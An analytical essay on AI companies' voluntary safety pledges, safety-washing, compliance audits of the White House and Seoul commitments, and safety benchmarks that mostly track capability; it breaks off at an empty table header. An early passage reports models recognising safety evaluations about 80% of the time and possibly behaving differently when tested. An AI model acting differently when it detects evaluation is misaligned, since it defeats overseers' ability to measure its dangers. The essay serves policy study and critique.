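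Two hypothetical labs have identical frameworks, and both promise to test before each release whether the model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. The first lab never runs the tests because its four-person evaluation team can't finish building them before each release date, and managers approve the launch anyway.

The second lab gives every model 500 multiple-choice questions about virology and sends the scores to its board. No model has reached the threshold. But the questions don't cover practical problems, such as working out why an experiment keeps failing. If those are a novice's main difficulty, a model could be dangerously good at solving them and still score below the threshold.

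An auditor could catch the first lab in an afternoon by asking for its test results. The second lab would pass the same audit because its records are complete. To find the second lab's fault, someone would have to understand the danger well enough to see that the test doesn't measure it.

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) found this second problem mainly in fields where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, what causes what and how well anything works. Frontier AI is such a field. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that testers can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. It also cites research in which models recognised safety evaluations with about 80% accuracy. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a well-designed test can miss a danger.

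Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reviewed research on decoupling and concluded that organisations under more scrutiny work harder to carry out policies they first adopted for show, but may still miss the goal. In one of their examples, the British police introduced part-time working, but the number of part-time posts barely rose. Closer monitoring can therefore make a careless AI company run its safety tests without making its models any safer.

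Bromley and Powell also argued that organisations that keep monitoring work whose connection to the goal is unclear develop more complicated structures, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their main purpose. At the second lab, staff might spend each year rewriting the framework and documenting scores when they could be designing a better test. But frequent revision can also be a sign of learning, which could explain Google DeepMind's four versions in two years.

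The same kind of document can hide very different practices. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on interviews with the leaders of 200 non-profits around San Francisco. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, but they differed in why they planned and how they used their plans. The non-profits were mostly small charities whose leaders described their own practices, so the study can't show how often AI companies neglect their policies. But it attributes unimplemented policies to a lack of will or a lack of capacity, and an outsider who sees only that the first lab ran no tests can't tell which was the cause.

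### What each party gains by taking part

Companies gain standing from the people they appear with. When President Biden convened seven AI companies at the White House to discuss safety, the invitation made them look like partners in managing the risk as well as sources of it, although the public learned little about how well they tested their models.

Signatories also gain a part in writing the standard. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the companies wanted a role in "helping to essentially develop the test by which they will be graded". That role can be defended, since in 2023 few people outside these companies knew enough to write a good test, and engineers can help to write a building code without weakening it. But engineers don't usually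 inspect their own buildings, whereas the Seoul signatories judge their own compliance. Nonnecke's complaint therefore applies more strongly to the Seoul commitments than to the earlier ones she was discussing.

Companies that write a standard may benefit from it for a long time. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, such as when carmakers influence the legal definition of a satisfactory car. Competitors then have to meet a standard that suits the established firms. The same could happen with frontier safety frameworks now that California law requires them.

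Host governments benefit as well. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew that the White House may have felt blocked by a divided Congress, and that officials "want to look like they're doing something". Her explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits the circumstances, since the administration could announce an agreement in weeks but couldn't pass a law alone. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen note in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (2024) that theorists of decoupling usually assume policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. If that assumption is wrong, a government and a company may both be content with a policy that exists mainly on paper.

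Participants can also give legitimacy to the scheme. Deephouse and colleagues describe research on the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary code for business, which suggests that the public judges such schemes partly by how it feels about their members. If so, a respected company that signs a pledge makes it look more serious, and the pledge then makes its less respected signatories look better.

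Non-profits that take part gain recognition and contacts. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies of Toronto non-profits in which organisations with endorsements and formal ties to others survived at higher rates. Legitimacy may not fully explain this, because such ties can also bring money, and partners may choose organisations that are already healthy.

Evaluators gain access to unreleased models, and they can do much less without it. The UK government's AI Security Institute depends on companies for this access. According to Rost, it can't compel a company to provide a model, and if a company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. This gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests, though Rost gives no example of the institute softening a finding. The institute's involvement can also make a company's testing look official, even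 though the company may end the arrangement whenever it likes.

### The criticism of the Bletchley summit

Three weeks after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc published an opinion piece about it. *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which quotes the safety researcher Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, criticises world leaders for lending legitimacy to an event shaped by companies and people with poor records.

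The piece accuses Elon Musk, whom Prime Minister Rishi Sunak interviewed around the summit, of ignoring regulatory standards and his own safety engineers at Tesla and Twitter. It accuses OpenAI of publicly asking for regulation while privately lobbying against it, treating data workers badly and hiding its environmental costs. It also compares OpenAI to a peanut company whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated products until a test came back clean.

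AlgoSoc offers no evidence that the summit changed anyone's opinion of these companies. A poor safety record can be a good reason for a government to summon a company, so whether attending gives the company legitimacy depends on the role it is given. Sunak treated Musk as an authority on safety by interviewing him about what governments should do, when he could have asked Musk to answer for his record. Many groups already harmed by AI systems were not invited, as AlgoSoc complains, so the summit gave them no comparable standing.

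The piece also makes a stronger argument, about means and ends. Companies try to make a model's output more reliable, but safety engineers have long known that reliable software can still be dangerous, because harm often comes from how people and other systems use it. A company could keep every promise to test its models and still miss such harm. But AlgoSoc goes too far when it claims that the real risks have nothing to do with what models can do. Rost reports that the AI Security Institute has since found that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience.

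### A failing grade in 2026

So far, legitimacy has meant what people believe about an organisation, but political philosophers also use the word for whether an authority is justified, whatever people believe. Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, uses it in this second sense. In April 2026 he assessed six arrangements that govern AI or have been proposed as models for governing it, rating each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The voluntary commitments of frontier labs did worst overall, failing on four dimensions, including legitimacy.

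Rost judges an arrangement's legitimacy by whether its decisions are backed by public reasons that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. A "strong" rating also requires authorisation through a deliberative legislative process. An arrangement is "failing" if it exercises "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation and private actors make the decisions without answering to the people affected. Rost rates the voluntary commitments as failing because the labs design them, choose the risks and interpret the results. He adds that the White House text came out of talks between officials and executives, with no public deliberation or legislation.

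These criteria almost decide the result in advance, because a company could publish excellent reasons for every threshold and still fail if no legislature had authorised it to set them. The rating therefore reflects the nature of voluntary arrangements in general more than how well these companies explain themselves. High ratings are also hard to get. None of the six cases is rated strong on legitimacy, and even the EU's AI Act, which an elected parliament passed, is rated only strained.

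A defender of pledges could also object that a company which limits its own conduct isn't exercising authority over anyone, so it doesn't need democratic approval. This is a good objection for a promise to watermark images, but it is weaker for a threshold on catastrophic risk, because the company is deciding how much danger to impose on people who have no say. Rost's failing grade is most convincing for decisions of that kind.

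His evidence has limits, most of which he states himself. He devised the framework and did all the ratings alone, and he can't tell whether voluntary commitments score badly because the models are so capable or because the institutions are so weak. He also calls self-reporting the labs' only accountability mechanism, although he notes elsewhere in the paper that some have let the AI Security Institute test models before release. Signatories of the EU code now answer to a regulator for some of what they promised.

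If pledges make the public more willing to let companies set these thresholds, they increase legitimacy in Suchman's sense without giving the companies the authorisation that Rost requires for legitimacy.

### When public ideals put pressure on the people who state them

Some scholars think a gap between words and practice can be useful. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, studied corporate social responsibility, the voluntary social and environmental promises of companies. They argued that talk about ideals can help to bring about change even when organisations don't fully live up to it. Applied to AI pledges, the argument has four premises:

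1. A company publicly states an ideal that it doesn't yet meet.
2. Employees, critics or officials notice the gap and quote the company's words back to it.
3. The company finds the contradiction embarrassing.
4. Changing its practice is easier than abandoning or rewriting the ideal.

If all four hold, practice should move towards the ideal.

Meyer and Rowan observed that an organisation which promises reform makes its present structure look illegitimate. This requires a specific promise. A company that says it will start testing for a danger draws attention to the fact that it hasn't been doing so, while a company that promises only "dialogue" doesn't admit to any failing.

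To notice a gap between an organisation's words and its practice, people must be able to see the practice and be free to talk about it. Employees are usually best placed to do this. When Lisa Koep interviewed corporate responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one executive described public statements as a "commitment device", according to a summary by Emerald Publishing. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the interviewees' own work includes such statements. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes how employees can disengage when managers keep persuading themselves with fine words while the contradictions remain. A company that wants its ideals to improve its practice has to allow open disagreement.

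The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig gave the best-known account of how embarrassment can make governments act on their stated principles, in *The Community Trap* (2001). Several members of the European Union had material reasons to resist admitting countries from central and eastern Europe, but the members had long described their community as open to all European democracies. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this, and the reluctant governments gave way because they couldn't openly refuse without damaging their credibility. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment, and it requires an audience whose good opinion the speaker values and a standard that the speaker can't easily disown. AI companies care about their standing with governments and staff, so they may meet the first condition, but they often don't meet the second.

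Unlike the European governments, which couldn't rewrite their community's founding ideals alone, an AI company can revise its own framework. Rost gives the example of Anthropic, which changed its policy in May 2025. Outside observers complained that the change had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. Senate Bill 53 makes it riskier for large developers to ignore their frameworks, although they still write the frameworks themselves.

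## What safety-washing is and how it works

A pledge can make a company look more careful without changing how the company works. Critics call this safety-washing, which means making people believe that an organisation or product is safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. The term is an accusation, and people use it loosely.

### From hotel towels to AI labs

In 1986 the biologist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment, but mainly wanted to cut their laundry bills. Three decades later, writers on technology policy adapted the term. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited "ethics washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018, and criticised policymakers for treating ethics as the "easy" or "soft" alternative to regulation. According to Times Higher Education's *Big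 tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology companies of funding academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, preferred "ethics bluewashing", meaning making misleading claims or adopting superficial measures "in order to appear more digitally ethical than one is".

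Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) brought the idea to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintained cheaply and spent millions advertising. He expected that as AI alignment research attracted more money and attention, more people would "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are". His example was a start-up training models to operate all kinds of software, which it called the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl admitted that he knew the company only from its website. One commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" among AI ethicists in 2018, so Scholl probably popularised the word rather than inventing it.

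Safety-washing is different from "AI washing", which *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) defines as exaggerating or falsely advertising the use of AI, such as when a firm sells ordinary software as intelligent.

### A claim, an audience and a gap

Safety-washing has three elements. An organisation presents itself or its product as safe, in words or through gestures such as setting up a safety team. An audience relies on this, perhaps by taking a job there or deciding to delay a law. The audience believes the organisation or product is safer than it is.

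A pledge that nobody believes may be empty, but it isn't safety-washing, because it misleads no one. The same is true of a pledge that people discount by the right amount. For example, an official who correctly assumes that half of all signatories are careless knows little about any one company but has no false belief about the signatories as a group.

A company can also mislead by choosing which facts to publish. Suppose it runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities and publishes only the seven that went well. Readers will think all the results were good unless they know there were ten tests, in which case they will suspect that the other three went badly. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, a review of research on misleading environmental claims, explain that hiding bad news fails with a sceptical audience but can succeed if the audience isn't sure the company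 has more to disclose.

Researchers could in principle measure how much a pledge misleads people. Lyon and Montgomery describe a test from advertising research, in which an advert is misleading if people who have seen it hold more false beliefs than people who haven't. For an AI pledge, researchers could show the press release to 500 people but not to another 500, then ask both groups whether outside experts can make the company halt a dangerous model. If 60% of the readers wrongly said yes, compared with 35% of the others, the press release would have misled about a quarter of its readers.

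### Does safety-washing require intent?

Floridi's definition includes a purpose ("in order to appear"), and in everyday speech the word suggests a trick. The purpose is worth keeping because some researchers work on biased or hateful output, others work on the risk of human extinction, and each group may think the other's work does little for safety. Without that requirement, either group could accuse the other of safety-washing merely because they disagree, even if the other is sincere. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) calls the corresponding excess among critics of technology ethics "ethics bashing".

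A loose definition can also apply to nearly everybody. Lyon and Montgomery report that the marketing firm TerraChoice examined 2,219 products with environmental claims and found that 98% had at least one of its "seven sins" of greenwashing, which include vagueness. Customers therefore can't use the charge of greenwashing to choose between these products.

Other scholars do not require intent. Delmas and Burbano (2011) define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. Nemes, Stabinsky and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Framework to Assess Greenwashing*, include communications that create false impressions "intentionally or not", and note that some greenwashing results from ignorance or clumsy public relations. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company meant, and a false impression can lead a legislator to drop a bill even if nobody planned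 it.

In a large company, safety-washing may happen without anyone planning it. A safety team writes an honest account of its tests, a press officer cuts the caveats to save space, and the chief executive repeats what is left. All three may be acting in good faith, yet the public ends up with a false belief that the safety team could have corrected.

This example suggests asking, as a compromise, whether the organisation knew, or could easily have found out, that its audience had misunderstood. That standard doesn't require proof of what anyone was thinking, but it spares people who were honestly mistaken. Intent then affects how much blame the organisation deserves. The best evidence of intent may be whether the organisation keeps repeating the claim after someone points out the misunderstanding, because it can then no longer call the misunderstanding an accident.

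### Failures that are not safety-washing

Suppose a lab promises to test every model for severe risks before release, but the tests run late and it releases one model without them. If the lab says so, it has broken its promise but been honest about it. Letting people think the tests were complete would be safety-washing.

Events can also make a promise impossible to keep. If the lab had agreed to send its results to a government institute, and a new government closed the institute, the lab would mislead people only if it kept advertising the arrangement.

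Vague promotional language is harder to classify. Some of the checklists that Nemes and colleagues reviewed treat it as a sign of greenwashing, but "we care deeply about safety" is so vague that few people would form a definite false belief from it. "Rigorously tested" can create one, because a reader will assume that somebody ran tests.

Finally, the lab may run its tests on time and report them honestly, but researchers later discover that the tests missed the real danger. This is means–ends decoupling, and the public knew as much as the lab did. It becomes safety-washing if the lab learns about the flaw and keeps citing the results as reassurance.

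### How a pledge can mislead

Vague verbs allow a company to claim success whatever it does. In the July 2023 text from the White House, companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information and to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could claim to have met the second commitment by hiring one more person. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria for deciding whether a company had fulfilled a commitment, so they had to devise 30 indicators to score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Vagueness can also enter during drafting. Of the 52 experts in the group that wrote the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, 23 came from companies. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, industry representatives in the group pressed for the removal of firm language. The terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable"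 disappeared, and the final version used "concerns" and "tensions".

A scope clause can narrow a promise without changing its opening statement. The July 2023 text opens with companies' duty to make sure "their products are safe before introducing them to the public". But where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Five of the eight commitments depend on this clause: red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content and publishing reports on new models. When they were announced, those five covered no model already available to the public. As CNAS (2023) pointed out, they also excluded future models no more capable than GPT-4 and, apparently, more specialised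 systems.

When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison from the industry's best model to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 for ability and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 80, the September text covers it and the July text doesn't. The change closed a loophole for firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never have built a model better than everyone else's. But if the company with the best model releases a cheaper one that scores 90, neither text covers it. The September text also replaced "released" with "produced", so a company that kept its strongest model in-house could argue that the weaker one it sold was out of scope.

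These examples assume that "current" means current at the time of each release. If it means 2023, the clause covers far more models, because most leading models since then have been better than GPT-4. Both texts are ambiguous on this point. The White House printed the clause openly, so careful readers could find it, but people who saw only the headings would have missed it.

Companies can also promise what they already do. Floridi uses the term "ethics shopping" for picking principles to "retrofit some pre-existing behaviours". Signatories of the White House commitments promise to reward people who find flaws, which they can do by adding AI to an "existing bug bounty" scheme. They also promise to guard unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which their shareholders would expect anyway. Such promises have some value because they make good practices harder to abandon, but they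 mislead people who think the pledge caused the practice. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they have changed anything.

A company that signs a pledge containing both cheap and expensive promises can keep only the cheap ones and still take credit for the whole pledge. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, which can require costly security work. The low security score fits this pattern but doesn't prove it, because the study counted only public evidence, companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some signatories develop few models of their own.

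A company that judges its own compliance can declare itself compliant. Wagner recalls a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. At the time, the company was facing a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which it had received without a legal basis, and by Wagner's account she blamed the British government. He therefore lists independent outside oversight among his minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously. The White House commitments included no such oversight.

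Quiet edits can weaken a promise after people have stopped paying attention to it. The September 2023 text keeps July's eight headings but adds qualifications under them. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they share information only in ways consistent with "contractual obligations". Since companies negotiate their own contracts, they could limit what they share by signing confidentiality agreements. This is a mild example, because both versions are public and the qualifications may have been added to suit a more varied group of signatories. Changes to companies' own websites are harder to follow. Wang and colleagues found that companies often withdraw documents or place them several layers deep in their websites, though this doesn't prove that the companies meant to hide them.

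### Presenting capability gains as safety progress

A company can also mislead people with test scores. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes, so their scores on many safety tests rise even if nobody has worked on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term specifically for misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. They investigated how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, mainly measure general ability.

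They began with a table of scores that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

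capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*

Here *B* is the rescaled table and *PC*₁ is the list of weights. Among 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results.

Next, they ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, counting higher results as safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

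| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
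| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

In "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024), scores on around half of the safety benchmarks studied were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety.

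Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores on the "disambiguated" questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, as a measure of safety. In these questions the passage settles the answer, so the model mostly has to read well, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ also has questions where the passage doesn't settle the answer and a model should say so. It included the disambiguated questions only as a point of comparison.

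The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is right more often. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

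These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, but later work supports part of the argument. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Ranking the models by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. They also found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, so a company could publish only the result that made its model look best.

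Other studies give reasons for caution about the numbers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. On one measure, the correlation with general knowledge fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty, so correlations from Ren and colleagues' 26 models may be imprecise too. In the same audit, a program that labelled every record of an agent's actions "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 real models on one benchmark's main measure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A test that awarded marks at random would also have a low correlation with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test only a single exchange with the model, although much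 real use is longer and more complicated.

A more basic objection is that a benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters. If a more capable model recommends fewer dangerous drug doses, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark may capture a real safety property, but they advise researchers to work on other problems, since the one it measures will probably shrink as models improve. A company can therefore truthfully report the better score, but it would mislead people if it presented the improvement as the result of special safety work or as proof that the model was less dangerous overall. In Ren and colleagues' data, the models that did better on TruthfulQA also tended to have more knowledge useful for making weapons.

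Published scores may also be a poor guide to how a company checks its own models. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks as intended, and participants said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations.

### Three hard cases

Some AI leaders warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe while racing to build the most powerful model. They aren't thereby claiming that their own lab is safe. They may sincerely believe that somebody will build such a model anyway, and that a careful company should get there first. They may be wrong, but if they admit to racing and explain why, they mislead nobody. Listeners may still infer more than they are told. Lyon and Montgomery describe a halo effect, in which consumers who learn that a firm's products are organic assume that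 it also uses renewable energy. Similarly, people who hear an executive speak gravely about extinction may assume that the company would stop if its own tests looked bad enough. If the executive knows that people believe this and that it is false, then relying on that belief to win their trust is safety-washing, even if the warning itself is true.

Another company's chief executive sincerely pledges to test every model for severe risks, but the budget contains no money for it. She may expect at the time to find the money. Her audience will assume the testing will happen, and the company can check its own accounts to see whether that is true. If it keeps repeating the pledge after it has had time to check, it is safety-washing, however sincere she is. It could avoid the accusation by saying that the testing has no funding yet, though it would get less credit for the pledge.

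An accurate statement can also mislead most of its readers. Suppose a company reports that none of its models has reached its threshold for helping with biological weapons. Many readers will conclude that the models can't help with such weapons, even though the company chose both the threshold and the test. Lyon and Montgomery note that people may infer too much even from carefully worded statements, so some misreading is unavoidable. The company's responsibility depends on how common and foreseeable the misreading is, and how easily the company could prevent it. If half of all readers get the wrong idea and one more sentence would correct most of them, the company is responsible for leaving that sentence out, but it has done enough if it includes the sentence and one reader in fifty still gets it wrong.

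## Whether AI companies have kept their pledges

How much a pledge misleads people depends largely on whether the company keeps it. Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of the White House commitments, scoring all sixteen signatories on what they had published by 31 December 2024. The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, because each signer promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date.

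### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues based their 30 yes-or-no questions on the wording of the eight commitments. For the commitment to reward people who report flaws, for instance, they asked whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, and separately whether its existing bug bounty programme covered its AI systems. They looked for answers in documents the companies had released, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and ignored news reports and leaks. A company got a point for each question if its documents showed that the answer was yes.

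Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The team attributed many of the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). The other ten companies scored between 53.3% (IBM) and 13.3% (Apple). The published version gives the mean as 53.3% in its results section but 54% in its abstract. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

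| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks, eight of which made no audio or image models |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google got full marks |
| Sharing information | 53% | All sixteen had joined a forum, but only two had agreements to share non-public information with government |
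| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the listed risks |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give a second average for weight security, 22.9%. The two averages differ because Palantir scores zero in one and full marks in the other. Weight security has the lowest score on both averages.

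Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, had only five months before the cut-off. The signing date may not explain the difference, because six of the first seven signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, much like the companies that signed in September. The leading developers may have scored well because they were already doing more of this work, or because they had more staff to write about it.

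### What a zero can mean

A zero in this study means the scorers found no published evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and said nothing. Only the commitment on public reports requires companies to publish anything about their own conduct. If twelve of the sixteen companies guarded their model weights well but only three described how, the average would be 19% when the true figure was 75%.

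Secrecy therefore makes companies look less compliant than they are. The effect is probably greatest for weight security, since describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company had met the standard, so others could probably say more without much risk.

Other parts of the method raise the scores. The researchers accepted companies' descriptions of their own work as evidence and gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some child sexual exploitation undetectable. Companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images.

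These errors bias the overall mean in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Secrecy is mostly not a problem when scoring promises to report publicly, because a company that publishes nothing hasn't done what it promised. The finding that five of the sixteen companies reported safety evaluations is therefore some of the study's best evidence of broken promises. But the scope clauses may excuse some of the other eleven, because the researchers scored each company on its flagship model, which wasn't necessarily powerful enough for the commitments to cover it.

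A company can also get credit for a commitment with very little effort. A year after the first seven companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed their progress for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, one commitment was worded loosely enough to let Google, Microsoft and Meta exclude jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, from their bug bounty programmes.

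Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI had broken the same commitment because its programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for it. OpenAI may have widened the programme by then, or the two assessments may have applied different standards. The White House text also lists self-replication among the risks to test for, but Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. Meta told Transformer that it tested its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. That is a reasonable but partial answer, because the text lists self-replication separately from cyber capabilities.

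Companies' own progress reports don't settle whether they have kept their pledges. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted that material under public reports. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying whether it covered AI. Anthropic's web page was more useful because it lists each commitment beside the actions the company says it has taken, so readers can at least check the claims one at a time.

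### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signers had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework for managing severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, shows which of the twenty signers had published one by March 2025.

| Position in March 2025 | The original sixteen signers | Signers who joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
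| Had published something related | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter AI safety practices, applied a tougher test by grading the original sixteen companies on every part of the promise. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten missed at least one part. They included Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

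xAI's February draft consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring.

The number of companies with frameworks stopped growing after the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, says that this number more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. But METR listed the same twelve companies in December as in March, so the whole increase came around the time of the summit. Mistral and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

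### How good the frameworks are

A company can meet the deadline with a poor framework. The Seoul signers promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

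The criteria come from industries with decades of experience and require more than the Seoul text does, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than on paper. It may be fairer to compare companies with the best that other AI companies have managed. A framework that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

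The researchers found that many frameworks are too vague to check. Companies often write that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and don't make clear who would decide. If such a company didn't pause, nobody could show that it had broken its pledge.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses AI companies' conduct more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 0 is an F.

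| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul? | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
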